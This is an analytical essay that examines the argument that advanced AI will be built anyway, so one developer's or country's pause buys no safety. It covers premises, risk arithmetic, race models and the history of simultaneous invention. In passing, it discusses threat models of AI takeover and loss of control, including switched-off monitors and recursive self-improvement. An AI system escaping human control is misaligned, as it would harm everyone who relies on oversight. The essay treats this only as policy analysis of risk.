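# The argument that AI will be built anyway, so one actor's caution buys no safety

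## What the argument claims

"Someone will build it anyway" is a common reply to the proposal that an AI company, or a whole country, should stop or slow its work on advanced AI. People who give this reply argue that other developers would fill the gap, so the one that held back would lose its place and the world would face the same danger from another developer's AI. Some of them, such as Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, think the danger is serious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he lists loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks. He also writes there that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or puts it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

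### Who builds frontier AI, and what it takes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building the next ones. Few companies do that work. In June 2026, Anthropic called for leading labs to agree on terms for a pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, counts OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, all American, among Anthropic's competitors. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, names DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Seed on the Chinese side. He thinks they trail American companies mainly because those companies can get more computing power.

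A developer first pre-trains a frontier model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts huge quantities of text well. Further training enables the model to answer questions, write software or carry out a long task alone. The chips come from few suppliers. Goldstein writes that Nvidia, AMD and Intel lead the market, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates manufacturing.

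Building AI also takes labour, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean). AI now does a good deal of this work. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. If this trend goes far enough, it leads to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Anthropic says this has not happened yet and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

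Anthropic also describes most progress in AI as incremental. Developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and really new ideas come years apart. If that is right, few companies can have a secret that a rival with enough chips and staff could not work out, which supports the argument that somebody else will build AI anyway. But it also makes chips the obvious thing to control, which weakens the argument.

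### The four premises

Spelled out, with "we" standing for whichever firm or country is thinking of stopping, the argument goes like this:

1. If we stop, others will build it.
2. They will do so almost as soon as we would have.
3. They will be no more careful than we are.
4. Our stopping will not change what they do.

Therefore our stopping buys no safety.

People often state only premise 1, which is probably the easiest of the four to believe, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone. Even if another company is certain to build the same system, one company's decision to stop can still improve safety. If the other company gets there two years later, researchers have two more years to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, and legislatures have two more years to act. If it gets there within a month but is much readier to hold back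 a model that misbehaves, the change of builder is itself an improvement. And if it is close behind and careless, seeing the leading company shut down its training runs may still push a government to regulate the whole industry.

Premise 3 has some slack in it. If the others are exactly as careful as we are, stopping is merely pointless. If they are less careful, stopping does harm, and this is the form that defenders of the AI companies tend to reach for. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives a mechanism. Precautions such as closer monitoring during training, or waiting when a situation looks risky, cost a company time and money. It can afford them only if it has some market power and a lead, meaning the time a follower would need to match what the leader can do now. If the leading companies paused, Decker argues, the trailing ones would catch up and companies would simply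 take on riskier strategies. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post; Decker writes that his views are independent of it.)

Premise 4 is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of its strategy. Amodei calls that strategy a "race to the top", in which showing that a company can build carefully and still make money leads AI companies to compete on safety. This only works if rivals watch what Anthropic does and adjust. If they would adjust to its safety practices, the argument has to explain why they would ignore its stopping. One answer is that companies copy a competitor that is winning, and a company that has stopped building AI is not winning. But that makes premise 4 a claim about which examples rivals follow, which needs to be checked.

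Read strictly, the four premises may also have implications that the people who use them would not accept. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he believes people can build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But if the premises hold strictly, stopping would do almost nothing for safety, because a rival would build the unsafe system on nearly the same schedule. Either he would have some other reason for stopping, such as not wanting to be the one who built it, or he does not hold all four premises strictly.

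### One firm, one country, or everybody

How plausible the premises are depends a great deal on who "we" are.

The clearest recent statement of the argument for a single firm is *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic. They think that slowing the technology down would likely be good, if anyone could do it effectively, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely lets the least cautious developers catch up. One lab could pause immediately, they write, and this "would change who the front-runner is", but it would not create the wider deliberation they find missing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had been blunter in February, when the company dropped its pledge never to train a model without advance assurance that its safety measures were adequate. He said that stopping alone "wouldn't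 actually help anyone" (quoted in Nolan).

The June wording is the more defensible of the two. Favaro and Clark write that a lone pause accomplishes "much less" than a joint one, which means it could still accomplish something. They don't estimate how soon a rival would reach the same point, and they give no evidence about how rivals would react. So the paper supports a weaker conclusion than the four premises do. Writers for the legal site Lawfare take a similar view. They think one lab's pause would accomplish little, but that one responsible course may be for frontier developers to stop and investigate.

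The paper also says that Anthropic "expects", but does not promise, that it would slow down or temporarily pause if systems existed that let developers check on one another and others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced labs, in several countries, would have to agree to stop on the same terms, and each would need outside checks that the others really had stopped. The agreement would have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides disputes. Anthropic thinks this is harder than past arms control because a developer can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, the inputs have many innocent uses, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. The paper cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that verification regimes are possible, but notes that they took decades to build.

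The argument depends on different facts for a country than for a firm. A government can bind every company on its territory, so the remaining rivals are abroad. For the United States, that mostly means China. (Goldstein complains that the word "China" never appears in Anthropic's June paper.) Amodei had made the national version of the argument earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he wrote that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed, whether by mutual agreement or by government order, authoritarian countries would keep going. This version depends on the gap between American and Chinese developers and on the Chinese government's intentions, so evidence that OpenAI would overtake a paused Anthropic within months does not support it.

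The strongest version of the argument is that no agreement could stop the technology either. Amodei also made this claim in his January essay, where he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". His reasons were that the recipe is very simple, the economic and military value is enormous, and there is no means of enforcement. He could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian states to stop. By September he was calling for a slower pace, though in November he still described stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". Only the claim that a pause is infeasible belongs to the argument that somebody will build AI anyway. His view that a pause is undesirable rests partly on the benefits of AI and on his belief that people can build it safely, and someone could accept that view while thinking a pause achievable.

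Goldstein partly agrees about feasibility. He thinks China is unlikely to cooperate and that a global pause is unachievable without it, but he still prefers a collective attempt with poor odds to doing nothing. Karpf (2026) rejects the premise outright in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because regulation shapes what companies find profitable. This shows that governments can change how a technology develops at home, but it does not address the worry about a rival state.

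The firm version does not support the version about agreements, and if anything weakens it. When rivals are closer and more strongly tempted to carry on, any one of them can achieve less alone, and all of them stand to gain more from a deal that binds everybody.

### Stopping alone and stopping together

Restraint is unilateral when one firm or country stops or slows without any promise that others will. It is conditional when an actor promises to stop or slow if named others verifiably do the same. It is coordinated when several actors have agreed to it and are keeping the agreement. Each kind can be a pause, which halts the training of more capable models, or pacing, which only slows it. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the frontier companies had all settled on the milder word, "pacing", by August 2026; OpenAI was pausing some work, but neither it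 nor Anthropic was stopping.

Unilateral steps can have very small effects. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, puts the delay at six weeks and cites his group's modelling, which estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, probably a slight underestimate.

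Most advocates of a pause want it to be coordinated rather than unilateral. In Scott Alexander's comic dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), a supporter keeps proposing a mutual, enforceable deal with China, and an opponent keeps replying that America cannot pause alone. "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" the supporter finally protests, and produces quotations. The campaign group PauseAI asks mainly for an international pause under a treaty that includes China. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent, wants enough major powers to declare themselves willing to halt that no country falls behind by agreeing. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a round of pause protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China, and then the rest of the world. Showing that a lone pause achieves nothing does not refute any of these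 people, and a critic would need the claim about agreements to do so.

Alexander's "almost nobody" is now slightly out of date. A June 2026 forum post, *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, considered a three-month halt by Anthropic alone. By November, Alexander was writing against a position he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". According to the definition quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), SURA holds that companies worried about alignment must stop whether or not the race continues without them, that worried employees should quit, and that a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress on its own. Mowshowitz defends reasonable forms of it. Anyone who holds the full position has to answer the four premises directly.

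Others have proposed a mixture. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which one company stops first, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if nobody follows. He argues that this can be easier than a conditional promise, because the company can define the pause around its existing teams, whereas a company that promises to pause when others do must commit to acting on ambiguous evidence. Lifland wants the United States to follow a similar plan. It would pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and negotiate hard. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as it safely could. Both plans would test premise 4 without assuming it is false, though the pauser could lose some of its lead while waiting.

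Many who accept the argument go from "stopping is useless" to "so we should get there first". *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes this camp as believing that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is inevitable and that their own company or country had better build it. Alexander's fallback if a mutual pause fails is more guarded. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarizes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the safety-minded companies widen their lead, pause among themselves when danger is close, and use the lead to make one system safe. Buterin objects that in practice this is the same as openly racing for dominance. Whether or not he is right, the plan needs a premise that is not among the four, which is that the leaders will stop and use their lead this way when the time comes. Alexander accepts that they might not, in a reply quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI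 Race*.

### What evidence bears on each premise

Premise 1 depends on who has the chips, money and staff to take over from a developer that stops, and on whether they want to. Premise 2 depends on how long other developers take to match the leader's models, and on how much of their progress is spillover from the leader's papers, products, model outputs and departing staff. Followers that rely on spillover will slow down when the leader does.

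Assessing premise 3 means comparing developers' safety records: what each one tests, what it has held back, and what it did when caution put it at a disadvantage. The best evidence on premise 4 is what firms and governments did after one developer showed restraint and, for the national version, what China has reason to do given its policies and its position in the race. Assessing the claim that no agreement could work requires evidence on whether inspectors could find a hidden training run, whether the small number of chip suppliers gives governments real leverage over who can build AI, and how earlier attempts to give up or delay a valuable technology turned out.

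## How the argument lowers the expected cost of being wrong

The four premises fit into one line of arithmetic, which shows how nearly true each of them has to be before stopping becomes pointless. The safety gained by stopping is

G = a − R × b × (1 − hD)

Here a is the chance of catastrophe if we build first, where catastrophe means something like human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. R is the chance that a rival builds the same thing if we stop, and b is the chance of catastrophe if the rival does. D is how many years later the rival would build it than we would have, and h is the share of the risk that each year of delay removes because researchers learn to make AI safer in the meantime. Stopping removes the risk a, and the rest of the formula is the risk that comes back through the rival. If G is 2%, stopping lowers the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points,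 while a negative G means that stopping raises it.

Premise 1 means that R is at or near 1, premise 2 that D is near zero, and premise 3 that b is at least as large as a. Premise 4 amounts to assuming that R, b and D would be the same whether or not rivals saw us stop.

The formula is simplified. It assumes there is no risk if nobody builds. It also needs a cut-off date, since a rival that arrives thirty years later could count either as a replacement with a very long delay or as no replacement. The term 1 − hD works only for short delays. With h at 20%, a six-year delay would give a negative risk, so (1 − h)^D is better for long delays. G covers only catastrophe, so a company might still have other reasons to build when G is positive.

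All the figures in the following cases are illustrations. Nobody has measured a, b or h.

| Case | a | b | R | D | h | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitute | 5% | 5% | 1 | 0 | any | 0 |
| Careless rival close behind | 5% | 8% | 1 | 6 months | 10% | −2.6 points |
| Slightly riskier rival, a year behind | 5% | 6% | 0.9 | 1 year | 20% | +0.7 points |

If a perfect substitute would take the actor's place, stopping changes nothing, which is the argument in its pure form. If a careless rival is six months behind, stopping adds 3 points of risk because the rival builds the AI instead, and the delay removes only 0.4 points. The rival would have to be roughly four years behind for the delay to offset the added risk.

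Stopping lowers the overall risk even if the rival a year behind us is more dangerous than we are. The 10% chance that nobody takes our place cuts the risk by 0.6 points and the year of delay cuts it by 1.1, while the more dangerous builder adds 1 point. With these values of R, D and h, stopping would raise the risk only if the rival were more than 39% more dangerous than we are.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith gives an example with two countries and much higher risks. (He works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself in the essay.) If you build superintelligence, the chance of extinction is 50%. If your competitor builds it first, the chance is 60%, and if neither of you rushes, it is 10%. Rushing therefore cuts the risk by ten percentage points if the competitor is certain to rush, and adds forty if it is certain not to. On these numbers, holding back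 lowers the risk of extinction if you think the chance that the competitor rushes is below 80%.

### An optimist who turns out to be wrong

When every builder faces the same risk, the size of that risk affects how much stopping helps, but not whether it helps. G becomes the risk multiplied by 1 − R(1 − hD). With R at 0.9 and hD at 0.1, G is 19% of the risk, whether the risk is 1% or 50%. So people as worried as Amodei can use the same argument as people who think the danger is slight.

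Suppose a company builds because it thinks the risk is small, but the true risk is 20% for every builder. If nobody else would have built, its decision added 20 percentage points of risk. But if R is 0.9 and hD is 0.1, there was a 90% chance that a rival would have built had the company stopped, and the delay would have cut the rival's risk from 20% to 18%. Stopping would then have left a total risk of 16.2%, so the company's regret, meaning the risk it could have avoided by stopping, is 3.8 points. If the company had put the chance of this mistake at one in four, its expected regret from the mistake would have been about 1 point, compared with 5 points if nobody else would have built.

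That is a large reduction, but if the catastrophe kills everyone, 3.8% of eight billion people is still about 300 million expected deaths. The regret falls to zero only if R is exactly 1 and the delay is worth nothing.

The discount also changes when a company ought to stop. Suppose a company would give up the project only if doing so cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 2 percentage points. With no rivals, it should stop once the risk passes 2%. With rivals as above, stopping removes only 19% of the risk, so it should stop once the risk passes about 10.5%. If it goes ahead believing the risk is 5% when the true risk is 20%, it has made a mistake by its own standard with or without rivals, because 20% is above both thresholds.

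Another reason 3.8 points may be too low is that it assumes R is the same whether AI is safe or dangerous. If the true risk is 20%, there may well be warning signs, and some rivals may stop when they see them. If that lowers R from 0.9 to 0.6, the regret rises to 9.2 points. But R would fall only if the warnings came before the catastrophe and rivals took them seriously.

### What a year of delay is worth

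The hardest of the five numbers to estimate may be h. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Gan starts from a guess in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Lifland's estimates. In its worked example, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which falls to about 40% if outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumes that a twelve-month pause would achieve the same cut, which makes h about 47%. With that h, the gain when the rival is a year behind triples to 2.1 points, though stopping still does harm when the rival is careless and close.

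The 47% is probably too high for a year of delay alone. The 40% was a guess about a whole regulatory system, which would also push companies towards safer designs and better monitoring. And when a single company stops, safety work lowers b only if the rival uses it.

Gan also tries other values for the productivity of safety research in a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). At three quarters of his main value, the year's pause cuts the risk from 86% to 60%. At double the main value, it cuts the risk from 32% to 6%. So h ranges from 30% to 82% depending on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

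Delay could even increase the danger if safety research achieved nothing in the meantime. Gan separates the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world, which accumulates every month, from the danger of training a stronger one. Slower progress means more months of exposure at each level of ability.

How much safety a delay adds also depends on when it happens. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI (AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can) becomes available, because researchers can then study the actual system. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then a slowdown. If he is right, a year of delay now adds less safety than a year of delay at that point. This is a reason to prefer "burning a lead", Carlsmith's term for staying in front and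 using the lead for safety work, to dropping out. But Bostrom's model has a single decision-maker who can pause for as long as it likes, while a company in a race can pause only for as long as its lead lasts, unless it is willing to fall behind.

Waiting also does harm, which G leaves out. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent many of them. Considering only the interests of people alive today, he finds in his simplest model that launching immediately is better than never launching if the risk is below about 97%. Someone who accepts this can justify launching without the argument about rivals.

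Carlsmith gives future generations more weight and gets a gentler test. Each year, about 0.75% of people die, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, he reckons, a year of delay is worth it as long as it removes somewhere between 0.1 and 1 point of AI risk. The 0.7 points gained when the rival is a year behind clear the bar for civilisation's survival easily, and fall just short of the bar for people alive today. (For them the real sum is worse, because in the one case in ten where no rival builds, the benefits don't arrive at all.)

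However, if a rival would build the same system at the same time, one company's decision to stop changes neither the risks nor the benefits. Patients get the same cures either way, so a company that holds premises 1 and 2 strictly can't offer those cures as a reason for building. It needs a reason that depends on who builds the system, such as its own profits, its greater care, or the politics of the country that ends up in control.

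### One shared risk, or one from each builder

The formula assumes that the first builder takes a single gamble for everybody. Many formal models of AI races do the same. In *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), several teams race to build the first AI and skimp on safety to get ahead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the chance of disaster in that model as depending only on how careful the winner was. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms and makes the danger depend only on the leader's progress, so a second firm close behind doesn't add to it.

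In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), either country avoids catastrophe 85% of the time if it races and wins. If one country holds back while the other races, the risk falls only to the extent that the country holding back might still win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has the most direct counterpart to G = 0. In its model, the shared catastrophe cancels out when a competitor compares its options, so the competitor's choice depends on the advantage of coming first.

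Even with a single gamble, the number of teams in the race can matter. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams can increase the danger. A company that leaves the race might therefore lower b slightly, because the remaining teams have one fewer competitor to beat.

Now suppose that five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one developer stops, the total falls to 7.8%, so it has removed nearly all of its own 2-point risk. Premise 1 is true in this example, since the other four still build. But they would have built either way, so their building adds no new risk to offset the reduction.

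A defender of the argument has to show that stopping brings in a new developer or makes the existing ones more dangerous. The other four could take over the fifth company's chips, staff and customers. If that raised each one's risk from 2% to 2.5%, the total risk would be back at 9.6%.

An optimist who turns out to be wrong also has more to regret when the risks are separate. If the true risk is 20% per developer, the total risk is 67% with five developers and 59% with four. Stopping would have lowered the total by 8 percentage points, about twice as much as in the earlier calculation. The reduction shrinks again when the risks are very high. At 50% per developer, going from five developers to four only lowers the total from 97% to 94%, because one of the others will almost certainly cause the catastrophe.

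Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* comes closest to a published model of one developer's exit. In it, three labs race through an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts half its computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts that research to almost nothing, the other two reduce their share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If a rule holds all three labs to the same very low level, the risk falls to 6%.

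Most of the 18-point drop from one lab's restraint comes from the way Gan sets up the risk, which makes it a weaker reply to the argument than it looks. He gives each lab a third of the total hazard and adds the three parts together. If one lab's part shrinks and the other two race exactly as before, the risk falls by 14 points, to about 61%. The other 4 points come from the rivals slowing down. If the first lab to arrive instead took a single gamble for everyone, most of those 14 points would disappear. Gan himself writes that his way of dividing the hazard does not estimate how much danger an additional lab would add.

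He also runs the model with two labs that share the same total hazard as the three labs did before. The risk is then 53%, because each lab has fewer competitors and less reason to hurry. The result agrees with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding and does not depend on each lab adding a separate danger. But it compares a two-lab industry with a three-lab one, and a company that stops today may leave its staff and customers to the others.

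### Loss of control, misuse and war

How much another developer adds to the risk of losing control of AI depends on why control would fail. If the standard way of training AI tends to produce systems with the wrong goals, every developer that uses it has the same problem, and a fifth developer adds little to the danger from the other four. If control fails through local mistakes, such as a botched training run or a switched-off monitor, each developer adds its own chance of disaster. Carlsmith similarly writes that alignment failures at two developers may not be fully correlated, in which case a second one rushing ahead creates additional risk.

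The risk is probably partly shared and partly independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the method itself is fatally flawed, plus an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each of five developers. The total risk is 9.7%, and it falls to 8.7% if one developer stops. Stopping removes nearly all of the one percentage point from that developer's own mistakes, but none of the five points from the shared flaw. It also matters whether the first success ends the danger. Gan assumes that it does, for example because a very capable AI that is still under control can help align later ones. If he is wrong, every later system brings a new risk.

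Misuse works differently, because a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs only one model that will give it. When several developers offer equally capable models, the one with the weakest safeguards largely determines the risk. Suppose four developers' models each carry a 1% risk of catastrophic misuse, a fifth developer's carries 4%, and attackers all use the fifth. The total risk is 4%. It stays at 4% if one of the careful developers stops, but drops to 1% if the careless one does. So the argument holds for a careful developer but fails for the most careless one, even though both can make it. A developer with a big lead is a special case, because even with good safeguards it may for a while be the only source of the most dangerous help. If it stops, would-be attackers have to wait for another developer to catch up.

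War fits neither pattern, because the danger lies in relations between states. A government might attack because it fears that another is about to gain an overwhelming advantage, so it makes little sense to give each builder its own share of that danger. If one of several American companies stops, the Chinese government has about as much to fear as before. If the whole United States stops, China has less reason to sabotage American data centres, but other countries may have more reason to fear China. For a government, b could therefore be lower than a for war and higher than a for loss of control. The government would have to judge which danger is greater before it could work out whether stopping makes anyone safer.

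## The case that advanced AI will be built regardless

R, the chance that somebody else builds the system, and D, how much later they do it, depend on who the rivals are. But a more general argument for inevitability doesn't rely on facts about rivals. On this view, useful inventions arrive when the world is ready for them, and no single person, firm or country can do much about it. If that is true of technology in general, R is close to 1 for anything worth building.

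### Simultaneous discovery

Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone on 14 February 1876, the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. Ten years later, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium. Sociologists call such cases "multiples". *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 of them, including calculus, natural selection and sunspots, which four men each discovered in 1611.

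Ogburn and Thomas concluded that no invention depends on a single inventor, and that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, as the steamboat did once there were boats and steam engines. In a 1961 paper discussed in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton went further, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those that only one person seems to have made. Ogburn had already explained why the single cases don't count against this. Once an invention is widely known, nobody has any reason to invent it again. Merton still thought that geniuses speed up discovery, since one great scientist does the work of a considerable number of lesser ones.

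Two years later, Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, stated two conditions that make a discovery "virtually inevitable". The necessary knowledge and tools must have accumulated, and an appreciable number of investigators must be paying attention to the problem. If one AI company stops while several others continue, both conditions still hold, and another company will probably get there. If governments halted the work everywhere, the second condition would fail. Simultaneous discovery therefore supports the claim that one company can't prevent advanced AI by stopping much better than it supports the claim that no agreement could work.

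The theory predicts a short gap between the first inventor and the second once the groundwork exists, but the length of the gap depends on what one counts. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937, but von Ohain's engine flew in 1939 and Whittle's in 1941. The list of 148 also includes Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which he presented in 1865 and three botanists rediscovered 35 years later, in 1900. Ogburn reasonably thought that cases like Mendel's had special explanations, but Mendel's case still shows that a second discovery can take decades.

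### How often somebody else has the same idea

*How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Clancy, collects studies that estimate how often researchers independently reach the same result. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at some point in their career, but only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. From this, Clancy estimates a risk of about 2.5% per project. Structural biologists deposit nearly all their protein models in a shared database, and more than one team had worked independently on about 2.9% of those proteins. For American patents, official disputes over who invented something first suggest a rate of only about 0.02%.

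Suppose a scientist drops a year-long project, and the chance that someone else publishes the idea stays at 2–3% a year. Clancy calculates a 54–67% chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years.

These figures count every idea equally, and most ideas are minor, so they are weaker evidence against inevitability than they look. Clancy himself thinks that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas people know will be big. People in the AI industry know that more capable AI would be big, so 2–3% a year is surely far too low for it. Still, the figures mean that generalizations about technology can't establish that a rival would soon replace a missing AI developer. That claim needs evidence that AI differs from the average idea.

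Lists of multiples also leave out everything that nobody pursued. Researchers who model discovery statistically call these missing discoveries "nulltons". Some of their models predict the same pattern of single, double and triple discoveries but different numbers of nulltons, so counting multiples can't settle how much people missed. *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a count of 23 people who invented incandescent light bulbs before Edison, but acknowledges that a convincing proof of inevitability would require rerunning history.

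### Arrival in the long run

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom makes a more careful claim about the long run, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. He conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually gain "all important basic capabilities" that any possible technology could give them.

Even if nobody funds the direct route to some capability, researchers may eventually reach it by an indirect one, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to reach. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues.

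The conjecture gives no dates. Bostrom allows that funding can bring some capabilities forward, that the order in which technologies arrive can affect the outcome, and that having a capability doesn't mean using it. A ban on advanced AI that lasted eighty years would be consistent with the conjecture. In the formula for G, the conjecture raises R towards 1 only if the cut-off date is far enough away, and with a cut-off that distant, D could be decades. The conjecture is a better argument against a permanent ban, because if progress elsewhere keeps making AI easier to build, the ban has to get stricter over time.

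In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a stronger mechanism, which he called military–economic adaptationism. Societies compete for wealth and security. When one of them adopts a more productive machine or a better weapon, it grows richer or stronger, and its rivals copy it, fall behind or lose a war. Nobody has to like the technology for this to happen. Over time, competition confines technology to paths that look predetermined, even if people made real choices along the way.

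Dafoe argued that determinists can be right at one scale while their opponents, who stress how social choices shape technology, are right at another. Someone studying a single factory over ten years will see many choices, while someone studying a continent over five centuries may see mostly selection.

If Dafoe is right, useful technologies should spread faster when rivalry is fiercer. Some evidence supports this. Research summarised by PoliSciData found that countries adopt new technologies more quickly when power is more widely spread among states, and that the shifts in power come before the changes in adoption. But adopting a technology is much easier than inventing it, and superintelligence hasn't been invented yet. Competition also rewards technologies that make their owners stronger. It could give a government a reason to build a system that would destroy whoever built it, but only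 if the government didn't believe the system would do so.

### Whether the path is already fixed

The boldest recent case for inevitability comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work. *The future of AI is already written* argues that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses now. The founders have an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the paper closes by inviting software engineers to "accelerate the inevitable". They also know the field well. Fortune reported that all three left Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, to start the company.

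They begin with what they call the tech tree, in which each technology depends on earlier ones. Nobody could have invented the telescope, for example, before people knew how to grind lenses. They argue that once the earlier technologies exist, the next one follows quickly, and they cite simultaneous discoveries as evidence. They also point to similarities between societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, currency, a hereditary nobility and tax collectors, even though the Old and New Worlds had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Their last argument is about incentives. They argue that people can hold back a technology that has good substitutes, but will fail to stop one that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

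The comparison with the Aztecs supports the idea that civilisations converge on the same technologies, but very slowly. Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the technologies that separate civilisations developed independently, though Ogburn thought that people had very probably invented it only once. Mesoamerican potters put wheels on small clay figures, but the Aztecs still had no carts some five thousand years after people in Eurasia started using them. Gaps that long don't help us estimate how soon a rival would replace a company that stopped this year.

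Over shorter periods, research communities that lose touch can diverge. The First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side. In research Clancy describes, the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had barely studied. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, was stuck on a problem for 20 years before he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on similar problems.

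Barnett and colleagues write that barriers will "only delay the inevitable", but they accept that delaying a transformative technology or regulating its use may be possible. If a delay is possible, premise 2 is in doubt. According to Mowshowitz in *You Better Mechanize*, the founders also started the company believing that AGI was relatively far off. So people can be sure that AI will automate everything without thinking that it will happen soon.

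### From "eventually" to "now anyway"

Only one of Barnett and colleagues' examples is about how quickly AI itself arrives. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, only about two years later. But the computing power was available partly because AI developers were already buying chips, which gave Nvidia a reason to make more. If those developers had lost interest in 2015, that computing power would probably have taken longer to become available.

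In other cases the groundwork has gone unused for a long time. The science and technology needed for the maser, the forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. The writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, suspects that such delays are common. In 1935 the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan estimated that the inventions he studied took an average of 176 years to go from the first idea to a working machine or patent. He put the time from the first serious work to important use at about 50 years.

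Neural networks, the technique behind today's frontier models, also went through long periods of neglect. Frank Rosenblatt introduced an early version, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. Interest faded after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a 1969 book on what simple perceptrons could not do. In 1974 Paul Werbos described a way to train networks with several layers, but the method became popular only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their version in 1986. The field then went out of fashion again. Most researchers accepted the technique only after 2012, when a team from Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a network trained on two gaming graphics cards.

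A determinist can answer that computers were too slow for most of that time. This is clearly right for large language models, since no amount of enthusiasm in 1974 would have produced GPT-4. But slow computers don't explain why a training method that worked on small problems took twelve years to attract attention. With different research fashions and grants, the field could probably have reached its 2012 result some years earlier or later.

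Cost also affects whether a technology gets built. Many of the discoveries on Ogburn and Thomas's list needed little more than a workshop, a telescope or some paper. Building frontier AI can take tens of billions of dollars, so a second inventor with the same idea also needs someone willing to fund it. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator whose tunnel was already partly dug, largely because of its cost, and more than thirty years later nobody has built one as powerful.

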